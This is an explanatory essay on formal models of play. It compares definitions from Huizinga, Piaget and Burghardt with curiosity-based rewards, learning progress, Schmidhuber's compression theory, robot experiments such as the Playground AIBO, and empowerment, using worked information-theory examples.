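# Empowerment and curiosity as formal models of play

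## What is play, and what does it mean to count options?

Formal models of play are attempts to express what moves a person, an animal or a machine to act when nobody has set a task, as a quantity that a computer can calculate. Most come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a numerical signal, and from developmental robotics, in which researchers build robots that learn somewhat as infants do. The two dominant ideas are curiosity, which rewards an agent for encountering or learning something new, and empowerment, which rewards it for keeping many outcomes within its reach. Some researchers call the resulting behaviour play, a word that historians, psychologists and students of animal behaviour had already been arguing over for decades.

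A four-year-old sits on a kitchen floor with a shoebox of marbles. She tips them out and rolls one at the skirting board, then another, then that one a dozen more times. After a while she lines them up by colour. When her brother adds a green one to the blue row, she crossly takes it out. Then she kneels behind the empty box and drives it under the table, making engine noises.

A model of this play has to account for several things. She started without being asked. She kept rolling the marble well after she could predict where it would go. She made up a rule for the blue row and enforced it. The box became a car in her game, though the box itself did not change. A model might explain the first ten rolls as an investigation into how marbles bounce and still not explain the row or the car.

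### Three accounts of play

In *Homo Ludens*, the Dutch historian Huizinga (1949) describes play as first of all voluntary; play to order is at best an imitation of it. Play also stands outside ordinary life, and the player knows this. Huizinga tells of a father who hugged his small son while the boy sat at the head of a row of chairs, pretending to be a train. The boy said, "Don't kiss the engine, Daddy, or the carriages won't think it's ..." Play keeps to its own limits of time and place, and its rules bind absolutely within them. This is why people forgive a cheat sooner than a spoil-sport, because the cheat still pretends to respect the game. Play brings no material profit. It also involves tension, because the player wants to succeed at something difficult.

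The scientific theories of Huizinga's day explained play as training for adult life, as relaxation, or as a way of letting off spare energy. He thought they all assumed that play must serve something other than play, and that they all left out the fun. Nature, he argued, could have given children the same benefits through mechanical exercises. He also held that fun "resists all analysis", which, if true, would rule out formal models of play. He asserts this more than he argues for it, but his underlying complaint is fair, since an account of what play is for may explain very little about what it is like to play or why anyone bothers.

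The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget worked from close observation of his own infants. In a chapter reprinted in *Play* (Bruner, Jolly and Sylva, 1976), he divides what a baby does with things into two processes. In accommodation, the child adjusts her movements to the object. In assimilation, she fits the object into something she can already do. Serious learning requires both. Play begins when assimilation continues on its own, so that a child who has learned to grasp or swing a thing now does it for the sake of doing it. Piaget thinks she enjoys both exercising an ability, which he calls "functional pleasure", and being the cause of something. One of his children, L., discovered that she could make the objects hanging over her cot swing. At first she studied them, hardly smiling. From about four months she swung them with a show of great joy, and she kept doing so for months. Another, T.,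 learned at seven months to push aside the hand that Piaget held between him and a toy. Soon he was forgetting the toy and pushing at the hand, roaring with laughter.

The timing in these stories is awkward for theories that explain play by learning. Piaget writes that an action on things becomes a game once the child has grasped the new phenomenon and it "offers no further scope for investigation". An agent rewarded for learning would lose interest at roughly that moment. On this account, exploration, in the sense of gathering information about what things are and what they do, would come before play and give way to it. The psychologist Corinne Hutt later made a similar distinction between exploration and play.

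Burghardt (2010), in *The Comparative Reach of Play and Brain*, needed a test that would work on a turtle. People recognise play in a dog because the dog acts, and seems to feel, as they do when they play, and that sort of sympathy gives out somewhere around the reptiles. His test has five criteria, and a behaviour must meet every one of them in at least one respect:

1. The behaviour is not fully functional in the form or setting in which it appears. Some part of it contributes nothing to the animal's current survival.
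2. It is spontaneous, voluntary, intentional, pleasurable, rewarding, reinforcing or autotelic, meaning done for its own sake. Any one of these will do.
3. It differs in structure or timing from the serious version of the same behaviour. It may be incomplete, exaggerated, awkward or precocious, or have an altered form, order or target.
4. The animal repeats it, in a similar but not rigidly fixed form, during at least part of its development.
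5. It starts when the animal is adequately fed, healthy, and free from acute or chronic stress and from strong competing urges such as foraging or mating. Mild stress, boredom included, may even help.

Some fish, insects and molluscs meet Burghardt's criteria for play. So did a young Komodo dragon at the National Zoo in Washington. It would grab old shoes and small boxes and shake them like a dog with a slipper, without trying to eat them, and it played tug-of-war with a favourite keeper. In humans, Burghardt counts doodling, gourmet cooking and an infant's first attempts to walk.

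All three men would agree that the girl with the marbles took up the activity freely, that she does it largely for its own sake, and that it does not fully serve any practical end on that kitchen floor. Those features make a working definition of play. In all three accounts, players also repeat the activity.

Play can still be useful. Bruner and colleagues describe an experiment in which children aged three to five had to clamp two sticks together to fish a prize out of a box beyond their reach. Of those who had simply played with the materials beforehand, 39% solved the problem unaided, compared with 41% of those who had watched the complete solution and 8% of those with no preparation. Each group had 36 children. Playing was, in effect, practice, but the children did not play in order to practise, which is all the working definition requires.

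Beyond this, definitions of play differ. Piaget puts pleasure near the centre. The Soviet psychologist Vygotsky (1978), in *The Role of Play in Development*, refused to define play by pleasure, since a pacifier can give a child keener pleasure than play does, and games that one can lose often bring displeasure. Burghardt lists pleasure as one of several marks, any of which is sufficient, because it is hard to tell whether a fish is enjoying itself. Huizinga finds rules in all play, whereas Piaget treats games with rules as the last of three kinds, after sensorimotor play and pretending. Burghardt's list does not mention rules. The psychologist Lillard, in *The Development of Play*, considers that list the most useful yet but doubts that its fifth item, freedom from stress, applies to children. Children played in concentration camps, and researchers have observed more pretend play in children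 under stress than in children at ease.

Lillard also reports an experiment in which Smith and Vollstedt showed 70 adults videotaped scenes of children. Half of the adults sorted the scenes into play and not play, and the other half rated them on five features of play that theorists had proposed. The best predictors of a scene being judged as play were that the behaviour was non-literal, that it was flexible, and that the child seemed to be in a good mood. Intrinsic motivation, the feature from which nearly every formal model starts, was not among them. Motives may be hard to see on tape, but the result suggests that when people call something play, they are responding to features, above all pretence, that a theory of motivation might never address.

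### States, actions and rewards

In reinforcement learning, the agent is whatever chooses the actions. At each moment the world is in some state, which here would be the positions and speeds of the marbles, the box and the girl's hands. The agent takes an action, such as pushing a marble to the left. The world then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number called the reward. A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. The agent learns by adjusting its policy to increase the total reward over time, and it doesn't need to know why it receives the rewards it does.

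With a task reward, a designer decides which outcome is worth having. For example, one point for every marble in the box at bedtime would produce an agent that tidies up. The computer calculates an intrinsic reward from the agent's own learning, predictions or control instead of a chosen outcome. It might use how badly the agent guessed where the marble would stop, or how much its guesses have improved since yesterday. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (Yiu, Allen and colleagues, 2025) contrasts external rewards with internal ones that have to do with knowledge. Among the internal rewards, it distinguishes a curiosity family, which includes information gain and novelty, from empowerment, which rewards an agent when its actions control what happens next, regardless of the results' value by any other standard.

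Whether an agent with an "intrinsic" reward does something for its own sake is part of what is in dispute, and the word "intrinsic" doesn't settle it. Huizinga's player is free to leave, whereas this agent pursues a quantity that a programmer chose. The tidying agent does the same, and the two differ only in how that quantity is calculated. *Is this machine playing?* (Cloos, Norelli and colleagues, 2026) makes much the same point about earlier curiosity-driven systems, in which an engineered signal still determines what counts as progress.

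### Coins, dice and reachable outcomes

Both families of reward lean on two ideas from information theory. Entropy is the average uncertainty of an outcome before it happens. A fair coin has one bit of entropy, the amount that a single yes-or-no answer can clear up. A coin with two heads has none. A bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because anyone who guesses heads will mostly be right. For outcomes *x* with probabilities *p(x)*, the entropy is

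H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

and when *n* outcomes are equally likely it comes to log₂ *n*, or about 2.58 bits for a fair six-sided die. (Natural logarithms give the same quantity in nats; one nat is about 1.44 bits.)

Mutual information is how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

where H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty about *Y* that remains for someone who knows *X*. Roll a die out of a friend's sight and tell her only that the number is even. Six possibilities become three, her uncertainty drops from about 2.58 bits to 1.58, and the hint was worth one bit.

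Let *X* be an action and *Y* its result. A girl places a coin on a table, choosing heads up half the time and tails up the other half. The result has one bit of entropy, and her choice accounts for all of it, so the mutual information is also one bit. If she instead chooses which side faces up on her thumb and then flips the coin, the result is just as uncertain, but her choice doesn't affect it, so the mutual information is zero. A reward for unpredictable results would treat the two activities alike, while a reward for control would favor placing the coin. On a wobbly table, where the coin stays as she placed it nine times in ten, the mutual information is about 0.53 bits. If she only ever places it heads up, the mutual information is zero even though her control is perfect, because nothing varies. Yiu and colleagues describe the same two requirements in words: the result has to follow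 the action, and the actions have to vary.

An option-counting measure values a situation by the number of outcomes an agent could bring about from it. The girl can bring about many more outcomes with marbles on the floor than with marbles in a jar she can't open. An agent that scored situations this way would get the lid off the jar and keep the marbles from rolling under the fridge. It would also do well to pick up a stick because, in an example from Yiu and colleagues, an agent that has learned how a moving stick shifts whatever it touches can later use one to pull in something out of reach. Empowerment, the best-known option-counting measure, uses mutual information instead of a simple count, so outcomes the agent can't reliably produce count for less.

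An option-counting measure scores a situation by what a person could do in it, whether or not she does any of it. If two girls tip out their marbles, and one plays all afternoon while the other sits looking at hers, their situations still score the same at the moment the marbles come to rest.

### What the argument is about

One side holds that play is what an agent does when it is rewarded for learning or for having options. Shaw, Lee and colleagues, a group of roboticists and developmental researchers, come close to this view in *Modeling Play in Early Infant Development* (2020). They ask whether anyone can build robots that play and develop like children, and they focus on play as free, spontaneous exploration, which novelty or information gain might drive in a machine. In one project they describe, a simulated robot arm learned to touch points on its own body, starting with the easy ones.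 However, they limit their account to forms of play that involve such exploration, and they concede that the concept of play still lacks a unifying theory.

Critics say such rewards describe how play explores but miss the rest of it. Lillard gives the example of children who play at being maids and really do clean the house. Their movements may match those of children doing a chore, but they represent what they are doing differently. Similarly, in the critics' best example, a shoebox pushed under a table passes through the same positions whether or not the child is pretending it is a car, so a measure that counts options using only the positions of objects cannot distinguish the two. Defenders of the measure can reply that the state should include pretend meanings, so that a box that might be a car or a boat offers more outcomes than one that is only a box. This is a reasonable fix, but it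 leaves whoever lists the states to decide most of what counts as an option, which the measure was supposed to determine.

Much of the argument makes no progress because people confuse three claims. The most modest, about behaviour, is that agents with these rewards do things that an observer would class as play. Anyone can test it by checking what an agent does against a list of criteria. Cloos and colleagues ran a test of this kind, though their agent had no curiosity reward. They gave an AI coding assistant a body on a simulated island with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Their instructions described it as curious and easily bored, and set it no task. Thirteen copies ran for thirty hours each. They built towers, bowled the rock at cubes and drew pictures on the ground; one accidentally threw the ring into the sea and built a heart as a memorial to it. The team compared this behaviour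 with criteria from Huizinga, Piaget, Burghardt and the philosopher Bernard Suits, who defined games by their unnecessary obstacles. They found self-made rules, repetition with variation, make-believe, and goals that the agents pursued for their own sake and were ready to drop. They leave open whether the agents enjoyed any of it.

A machine can meet most or all of the criteria for play without any intrinsic reward. Training on human writing presumably gives it some help, although the team argues that memorised examples can't be the whole explanation, since the agents learned new techniques in a world they had never encountered. So play-like behaviour is rather weak evidence about what is driving it.

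A more demanding claim is that the measures predict human play, such as which toy a child picks up, how long she stays with it, and when she drops it for something else. Only experiments with people can settle this. Yiu and colleagues ran one on how children and adults use signs of their own control to work out what causes what. A reward might produce playful robots but fail to predict children's play, because the robots came to play in a way no child does. It might also predict only a small part of a child's play, such as the first ten rolls of the marble.

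The boldest claim is that the measures capture what is good about play, so that more of the quantity means better play. Success with robots and with predictions would not establish this, because a measure can predict behaviour well without capturing what makes play good. Huizinga's objection is strongest here, since an option is good for the sake of the outcome it leads to, while the fun of rolling a marble is in the rolling. The question matters to engineers because an assistant designed to maximise a child's options could meet that goal perfectly by interrupting her game every few minutes to put another toy within reach.

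## How is curiosity turned into a reward, and does the reward produce play?

*Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Oudeyer, 2018) uses the example of a baby to explain why anyone would build a machine that ignores the task in front of it. The baby, eight or nine months old, sees a box of sweets on top of a cupboard. It can't stand, crawls badly, and knows chairs only as obstacles, so if it tries only to get closer to the sweets, it will get no further than the foot of the cupboard. If it forgets the sweets and goes back to its toys, it will be able to walk, push a chair and climb on it some months later. A robot has the same difficulty when it is rewarded only for moving a ball that it can't yet reach. Every attempt earns zero, so the learning program has no way to tell which attempts were better.

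Engineers therefore add an intrinsic reward to the task reward:

r = r_task + β · r_intrinsic

The number β sets the weight of the curiosity reward relative to the task reward. When there is no task reward, curiosity alone drives the agent, and researchers who build such agents are the most likely to talk about play. The usual curiosity rewards measure how rarely the agent has encountered a situation, how badly it predicted what happened there, or how fast its predictions are improving.

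### Novelty and prediction error

The simplest way to reward novelty is to count visits. If *N(s)* is the number of times the agent has already been in state *s*, a common formula is

r = 1 / √(N(s) + 1)

The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a state it has never visited, 0.5 for a state it has visited three times, and 0.1 for one it has visited 99 times. In *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, Oudeyer and Kaplan express the same idea with probabilities as r = C · (1 − P(e)), where C is a constant, so the reward is larger when the event *e* was less likely.

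Counting how often an agent has visited each state works on a chessboard, where positions recur, but not on a kitchen floor, where a marble never stops in exactly the same place twice. Programmers can instead count groups of similar states, or reward the agent according to how far a new state is from the nearest one it remembers. A lifelong count runs over the agent's whole life, while an episodic count restarts each session, so that familiar places earn a reward again. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026), a comparison of 24 intrinsic rewards, found that combining the two prepared agents best for new visual tasks.

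Prediction error needs no count. The agent predicts what it will observe next, and the reward is the distance between the prediction *ŝ* and the observation *s*:

r = ‖ŝ − s‖

In 1990 the German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described an agent with two neural networks. One predicted the agent's sensory inputs, and the other chose its actions and was rewarded in proportion to the first network's mistakes. In his later survey, *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, Schmidhuber (2010) calls it optimistic to assume, as this design does, that predictions will improve wherever they are bad.

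An agent rewarded for prediction error can keep earning reward by watching a television tuned to static. Every frame is random, so watching never helps the agent predict the next one, and the error stays high. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. In *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, Hou, An and Du (2025) distinguish a television that is already on from one that the agent switches on with a remote. They trace the problem to prediction error combining two kinds of uncertainty: epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the agent's ignorance and shrinks as it gathers data, and aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the world and doesn't shrink. Rewarding the agent for reaching states it has rarely visited doesn't solve the problem either, because each frame of static is new to it.

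The trap doesn't require real randomness. In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) imagine a robot that repeatedly runs into a wall at full speed because it can't predict how it will bounce. Classical mechanics determines the bounce, but the robot would need to know every physical property of its own body and of the wall to predict it, so to this robot the bounce is as unpredictable as random noise.

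### Learning progress

The remedy, which Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, is to reward the fall in the error and ignore its size:

r = E(before) − E(after)

Suppose an agent can watch static, drop a marble into an open box, or bounce a marble off the skirting board and predict where it will stop. Its prediction errors, invented for this example, run from 0 to 1. Static gives an error of 0.9 every time. Dropping gives 0.1 every time, since the agent has already mastered it. Bouncing gives 0.8 on the first try, then 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, where it stays because no two throws are quite alike. The agent starts by trying each activity twice, so that it has two errors to compare.

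| Tries at bouncing so far | Progress on static | Progress on dropping | Progress on bouncing | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 | bouncing |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2 | bouncing |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 | bouncing |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 | no preference |

An agent rewarded for prediction error would choose the static at every step, because its error of 0.9 is higher than even the 0.8 for the first bounce. The learning-progress agent never returns to the static. It keeps bouncing while the error falls and stops when the error levels off at 0.2, although it still predicts bounces less accurately than drops.

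An agent rewarded for learning progress will eventually stop bouncing the marble. The rewards from bouncing, 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1, add up to 0.6, which is the first error minus the last, because each error in between is added once and subtracted once. No activity can therefore give more reward in total than the error it began with. Static can reward an error-seeking agent forever, but the reward from learning progress runs out unless the world changes. If someone lays a carpet, the error on bouncing will jump, giving a negative reward, and then fall again as the agent learns how marbles behave on wool.

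Measuring learning progress means comparing two prediction errors, and these have to come from comparable situations. Oudeyer and Kaplan describe a robot that has been trying to predict a leaf in the wind and then turns to a white wall. Its error drops sharply, so a program that ignored the change of situation would give it a large reward even though it had learned nothing. Schmidhuber's solution was to test the predictor on the same data before and after an update. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner had their robot sort its experiences into groups of similar ones and measure progress within each group. Hou and colleagues train a second network to estimate how wrong the previous version of the predictor would have been in the present situation, and subtract the current error from that estimate. Assuming a simple form of noise, they prove that this reward is zero exactly when the agent has learned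 nothing. In tests with added noise, which included a three-dimensional maze and Atari games, their agent explored more of the maze and scored higher in the games than the agents it was compared with.

### Fun as compression

Schmidhuber built a much larger theory on the same subtraction. He replaces the predictor with a compressor, a program that stores everything the agent has seen and done in as few bits as it can without losing any of it. Prediction and compression go together, because whatever a program can predict it doesn't need to store. The intrinsic reward is the number of bits that learning has just saved:

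r = (bits the old compressor needs for the history) − (bits the new one needs for the same history)

Suppose an agent needs 1,000 bits to store a raw list of a hundred marble throws. It then discovers that a marble leaves the skirting board at about the same angle it arrived. Storing this rule takes 50 bits and correcting its errors takes another 150, so the discovery saves 800 bits, a saving that Schmidhuber calls "fun".

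He applies this to a joke in which the "Four Big F's" that drive living things turn out to be feeding, fighting, fleeing and mating. The listener expects another word beginning with F, so "mating" takes extra bits to store. A moment later the listener sees which F-word it stands for, the whole line compresses better than before, and this sudden saving is what amuses. A melody pleases when it is unfamiliar enough to contain a new regularity and familiar enough for the listener to find it. After twenty hearings in a row, the listener has no new regularity left to find. Newton's law of gravity likewise compressed a great many observations of falling apples. On this account, artists and physicists are doing the same thing as a baby when they aren't occupied with outside rewards. The baby is the example of play in his theory. When it isn't hungry or thirsty, it experiments to find out what happens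 when it moves its eyes, fingers or tongue.

Schmidhuber's theory is about as direct a reply as anyone has given to Huizinga's remark that fun resists analysis. It also correctly predicts that people find both a blank wall and a screen of static dull, whereas prediction error does not. But the theory rests on illustrations, and some savings give nobody any enjoyment. A householder who works out that the council now collects the bins every second Wednesday has compressed the future considerably but will not find it fun. Schmidhuber could answer that the saving has to be quick, or large for the effort. Perhaps so, but then fun depends partly on something besides the number of bits saved. At most the examples make it plausible that learning is one source of fun.

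### Knowledge and competence

By 2008 there were enough of these rewards that Oudeyer and Kaplan set out to classify them. They first distinguish "intrinsic" from "internal" motivation, which engineers tend to confuse. A child who does his homework because he dreams of a certain job has an internal motive, but he is working for the job. He is intrinsically motivated only if he does the homework for fun.

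They then divide the rewards mainly by what the agent compares. Knowledge-based rewards compare what the agent expected with what happened. Novelty, prediction error and learning progress all belong here, and so, in their scheme, does empowerment. Competence-based rewards compare a goal that the agent has set itself with what it managed to do. If *d(g)* is the distance by which it missed goal *g*, it can earn a reward for improving its aim:

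r = d(g) on earlier attempts − d(g) now

They link this to "flow", the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's word for absorption in a task that is neither too easy nor too hard. (A smaller, "morphological" class looks only at patterns in what the agent senses at the moment, such as a sound and a movement that coincide.)

Suppose a girl is tossing marbles into a cup across the room. Her aim is poor, but as soon as a marble leaves her hand she can tell that it will miss. A knowledge-based reward would lead her to do something else, because she already predicts her throws well, while a competence-based reward would keep her tossing for as long as her aim improved. Schmidhuber objects that the distinction is empty, because testing whether an action reached its goal is just testing a prediction. He is right that the formulas have the same shape, but the two rewards still lead to different behavior.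 Competence-based agents have to choose their own goals, which raises questions that Oudeyer and Kaplan thought researchers had barely begun to explore.

Their scheme defines intrinsic motivation as interest that depends on comparing pieces of information "independently of their semantics", that is, of what the information means. Imaginary stimuli are allowed, so the engine noises a child hears in her head could count as a pattern, but the idea that the shoebox is a *car* could not. They also class a reward for familiarity as intrinsic. This reward, r = C / error, is highest when everything goes as predicted, and it will typically not make an agent explore, so even in their scheme acting without a task is not the same as being curious.

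### A robot dog on a play mat

Oudeyer and colleagues tested learning progress in the Playground Experiment. They put a Sony AIBO robot dog on a baby's play mat with several toys, including one it could bite and one it could bash. The dog couldn't walk, but it could turn its head, bash with a foreleg, and crouch and bite. It controlled these movements with five numbers, such as the angle of the head and the strength of the blow. Three yes-or-no sensors registered whether it saw a toy, had something in its mouth, or had something swinging in front of it. At the start, the program contained no information about how actions and sensors were connected, such as the fact that biting does something only when a toy is in front of the dog's mouth.

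About once a second the program went through the same loop:

1. It drew up a list of possible actions.
2. For each one, it looked up the group of similar past experiences to which that action belonged, and how fast the prediction errors in that group had been falling.
3. It usually took the action from the group with the fastest fall, and sometimes acted at random.
4. It compared the sensors with its prediction and stored the result. When a group grew too large, it split the group in two.

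In the run the team describes in most detail, the dog first moved at random and hardly ever touched a toy. Then it stopped biting and bashing and only looked around. Next it spent a period biting in every direction, mostly at empty air, and another bashing in every direction. After that it looked back and forth around one toy, which moved in and out of view. Finally it repeatedly bit the toy that could be bitten, and later repeatedly bashed the one that could be bashed.

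One run on the real robot took most of a day. The team therefore recorded several thousand of its actions, trained a simulation on them, and ran the simulation 200 times. The simulated dog reached a period of repeatedly biting the right toy in every run, and a period of repeatedly bashing the right toy in 78% of runs. The full sequence, in which looking came first and aimless attempts came before successful ones, appeared in 34% of runs. Some runs went quite differently, and the team compares this with infants, most of whom sit before they crawl, though a few crawl first.

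Nobody had programmed these stages, although the robot's design had a lot to do with their order. The robot tended to start with looking, which takes two numbers, then move on to biting, which takes three, and bashing, which takes four. After each action, the program waited until the toys had come to rest where they were before. This made the world learnable within a day, but it also meant that the robot could not build on what it had done a minute earlier, as it would need to do to make a row of marbles.

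A simpler experiment by the same team tested the noise trap directly. A simulated wheeled robot could make sounds that controlled a toy. Low notes made the toy move at random, high notes made it jump to the robot, and middle notes kept it still, so that its distance from the robot depended on how the robot drove. The learning-progress robot soon settled on the high notes, whose effects were easy to predict, then moved on to the middle ones, and largely avoided the low ones. Over 100 repetitions, it learned the middle range about 2.6 times as fast as a robot acting at random. A robot that sought the largest errors spent its time in situations where it could learn nothing.

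The Playground dog is still the standard illustration. *Curiosity and Metacognition* (Desvaux, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) uses it to present curiosity as two loops. One loop learns to predict the world, and the other tracks the prediction errors and gives a reward when they shrink.

### An agent that "learns to play"

Ten years later, deep neural networks let an agent learn from images instead of hand-made sensors. Haber, Mrowca and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Play With Intrinsically-Motivated, Self-Aware Agents*, put a simulated sphere with a camera in a room ten metres square with one or two objects, such as cones and cylinders. The sphere could roll, turn, and push or twist any object in view and within two metres.

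The agent had two networks. In the most successful version, the "world-model" inferred which action had been taken from images before and after it. The "self-model" predicted how badly the world-model would do over the next few moments for any action the agent might take. The agent favoured the actions with the worst predicted performance. This is the old reward for prediction error, except that the agent could anticipate the world-model's errors and steer towards them.

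At first the agent mostly rolled about, and the world-model learned how the view changes with movement. Once that was easy, its error began to rise again, because the agent had turned to the objects, whose movements are much harder to work out. By the end, the agent had an object within reach in about 61% of frames, against 0.4% for a version that acted at random. With two objects in the room and a self-model that predicted 40 steps ahead, the agent also brought the objects together and acted on both. It never did this with a self-model that predicted only five steps ahead. The practice also improved the agent's vision. With one object in the room, the curious agent's network identified which of sixteen shapes was present 28.5% of the time, compared with 12.3% for the random version.

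The paper reports that the agent learns to "play", and it measures play as the share of time the agent spends in a "play state", meaning that an object is in view and close enough to push. By that measure, a girl who sits sulking in front of her marbles is playing. The measure shows that curiosity drew the agent to objects, but it can't show what kind of activity followed.

The agent could also still fall into the noise trap. If it presses a block straight down into the floor, the block doesn't move regardless of the force, so no network can tell from the images how much force the agent used. The error never goes away, so the agent keeps getting rewarded for pressing on the block. A variant designed to guard against this spent only 12.8% of its time with objects, and Haber and colleagues could not say whether it had solved the problem. They suggested learning progress as one thing to try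 next.

### Playful machines and newer robots

The German roboticists Ralf Der and Georg Martius took a different route in their book *The Playful Machine* (2012). Their robots keep no record of novelty or of progress. Roughly, the controller amplifies small movements of the body as long as it can still predict what the sensors will register, and robots of various shapes begin to roll, swing or crawl in ways that suit their bodies. Martius and others later worked with a related quantity, predictive information, which Oudeyer lists among the rewards for exploration. It is the mutual information between what the sensors register now and what they register next:

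I(S_now; S_next) = H(S_next) − H(S_next | S_now)

A robot lying still scores zero because nothing varies. A robot watching static also scores zero, because one frame doesn't help predict the next. A robot rolling about in a varied but regular way scores well for as long as it keeps rolling, whereas a reward for learning progress runs out.

Recent projects have mostly kept the old rewards and applied them to different activities. In *Baby Sophia* (Zarifis, Chalkiadakis and colleagues, 2025), a simulated infant robot uses its own body as a toy. It earns rewards for touching itself in new places, and it progresses from random flailing to deliberate reaching. *Learning to See through Action* (Zarifis, Filntisis and colleagues, 2026) trains robot arms on curiosity alone. Their reward is the sum of two errors: how badly the robot's vision system reproduces what the camera sees, and how badly the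 robot predicts what its next action will do to the picture. The arms learned to see better with both errors than with the first alone. In *Curiosity-Driven Development of Action and Language in Robots Through Self-Exploration* (2025), robots learned to carry out instructions such as "watch" and "push forward". Those without curiosity reached 80.8% success, but only after twice as much training as the fully curious ones. Curiosity there helps the robots learn assigned tasks faster, which is different from free play.

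The boldest use of the word comes from Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Playful Agentic Robot Learning*. A team of language models looks at a scene, proposes things to try, writes programs that make a robot arm try them, and saves the programs that work. To choose among the proposals, the system multiplies two scores. The first is the visit count from above, applied to combinations of an object and a skill. The second is

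F = 4 · r̄ · (1 − r̄)

where *r̄* is how often the skills involved have succeeded so far. F is 1 when they succeed half the time, 0.36 when they succeed nine times in ten, and 0 when they always or never succeed. This favours tasks of middling difficulty, which is usually a decent stand-in for tasks on which one can improve. It isn't the same thing, though. A robot that tried to call the toss of a coin would succeed half the time for ever and keep a nearly perfect F, and only the visit count would eventually move it on to something else.

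After this period of play, the full system solved 43.8% of a set of unfamiliar manipulation tasks, while an earlier coding agent without play solved 23.2%. Some of that gain presumably comes from better planning and checking. Zhang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by giving the saved programs to the earlier agent and changing nothing else. The agent's success rate rose by 8.9 percentage points in a simulator where the robot had never played.

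Those figures show that the practice was useful. They are the team's only measure of play, and the system switches play off when the real tasks begin. Being useful for later tasks doesn't by itself disqualify the robot's activity as play, just as it didn't for the children with the sticks and the box, because the formula that picks the activities has no term for those tasks. But the figures would have been just as good if the robot had been doing drills.

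### Would a biologist call it play?

Oudeyer and colleagues write that infants mostly do things for their own sake and that this is "the essence of play". They don't check their robot's behaviour against a definition of play. Burghardt's five criteria allow such a check, and a behaviour must meet all five to count as play.

The dog's biting meets Burghardt's first criterion for play because it does nothing for the dog's survival, but neither does any of its other behaviour. The biting is rewarding, which meets the second criterion, but so is everything that any reinforcement learner does, including the agent that tidies marbles for points. The dog genuinely meets the criterion of repeating its actions with variations. It meets the criterion of being free from hunger, fear and competing urges only because it has none. The remaining criterion is that play should differ from the serious version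 of the same behaviour, as a puppy's bite differs from a bite meant to hurt, and it can't be applied because the dog has no serious bite. The dog meets most of the criteria trivially and can't be tested on the last because Burghardt wrote them for animals that have to work to survive when they aren't playing.

An engineer could supply the missing test by giving the robot dog a battery that runs down and a job that involves biting, such as fetching slippers, then checking whether it also bites when it is charged and off duty, and whether it bites differently. Neither the Playground team nor Haber and colleagues tried anything like this. Both groups demonstrated self-directed exploration that moves from easy things to harder ones, which earlier machines had rarely managed, and they called it play because it looked like what infants do on a mat.

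In one respect, a learning-progress agent behaves less like a playing infant than has been suggested. Shaw and colleagues observe that infants who meet something new often try to repeat the experience and visibly enjoy their own activity. Piaget's daughter L. did this with the objects that swung over her cot. A learning-progress agent in her place would have studied the objects during the weeks when she did not smile, and stopped at about the point when she began to enjoy them.

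## How does empowerment count options, and does an agent that maximises it play?

A reward for control, unlike a reward for learning, could have kept Piaget's daughter L. swinging the objects over her cot for months, since she could still make them swing whenever she liked. Empowerment is such a reward. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005) as a single quantity that could guide any animal or robot, whatever its body and surroundings. Their advice to a creature that doesn't know what to do is "everything else being equal, keep your options open." They had noticed that many kinds of success amount to having more options. Money lets a person do more things, high rank gives a chimpanzee a wider choice of mates, and good players of the board game Othello try to keep many moves available.

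### From a telegraph line to a corridor

The definition comes from the theory of communication. Someone sends a signal down a line, and someone else receives a version of it that noise may have garbled. The capacity of the line is the most information that the received signal can carry about the sent one, provided the sender uses the different signals in the best proportions. Klyubin and colleagues treat an agent's next *n* actions as the signal, and what the agent senses after the last of them as the message received. Empowerment in a state *s* is the capacity of that line:

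E(s) = max I(A₁ … Aₙ ; Sₙ | s)

The maximum runs over every way of assigning probabilities to sequences of *n* actions, so empowerment does not depend on what the agent usually does. A girl who always places her coin heads up transmits no information through it, but her empowerment over the coin is still one bit because she could place it either way.

Here the mutual information is

I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

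In a deterministic world, anyone who knows the actions also knows the result, so the second term is zero and only H(S) remains. H(S) is largest when all the reachable states are equally likely, like the faces of a fair die. Without noise, therefore,

E(s) = log₂ (number of states reachable in *n* steps)

Noise makes the second term positive, which lowers the score. An agent with a hundred actions has no empowerment if it senses the same result from all of them.

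A corridor of five cells is enough to show how this works. At each step the agent can move left, stay or move right, and walking into a wall leaves it where it was. With a horizon of two steps, the calculation looks like this:

| Starting cell | Cells within two steps | Empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1, 2, 3 | log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | log₂ 4 = 2 bits |
| 3 (centre) | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits |
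| 4 | 2, 3, 4, 5 | log₂ 4 = 2 bits |
| 5 (right end) | 3, 4, 5 | log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits |

There are nine sequences of two actions, but from the centre they lead to only five cells. Three of the nine (left then right, right then left, and staying twice) end up back in the centre. An agent that picked among the nine at random would finish there too often, and its actions would carry only 2.20 bits. It could get the full 2.32 bits by choosing one sequence for each cell and using all five equally.

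If the centre is slippery, then one time in five an agent starting there ends up in one of the five cells at random, whatever it does. The centre's empowerment drops to about 1.37 bits, which is less than at the ends, even though the agent can still reach every cell.

A greedy empowerment agent compares the cells it could occupy next and goes to the one with the highest score. In the dry corridor it walks from the left end to cell 2, then to cell 3. Both neighbours of cell 3 score lower, so the agent stays there. The centre scores highest because the agent can reach both ends from it, but after arriving the agent never goes to either.

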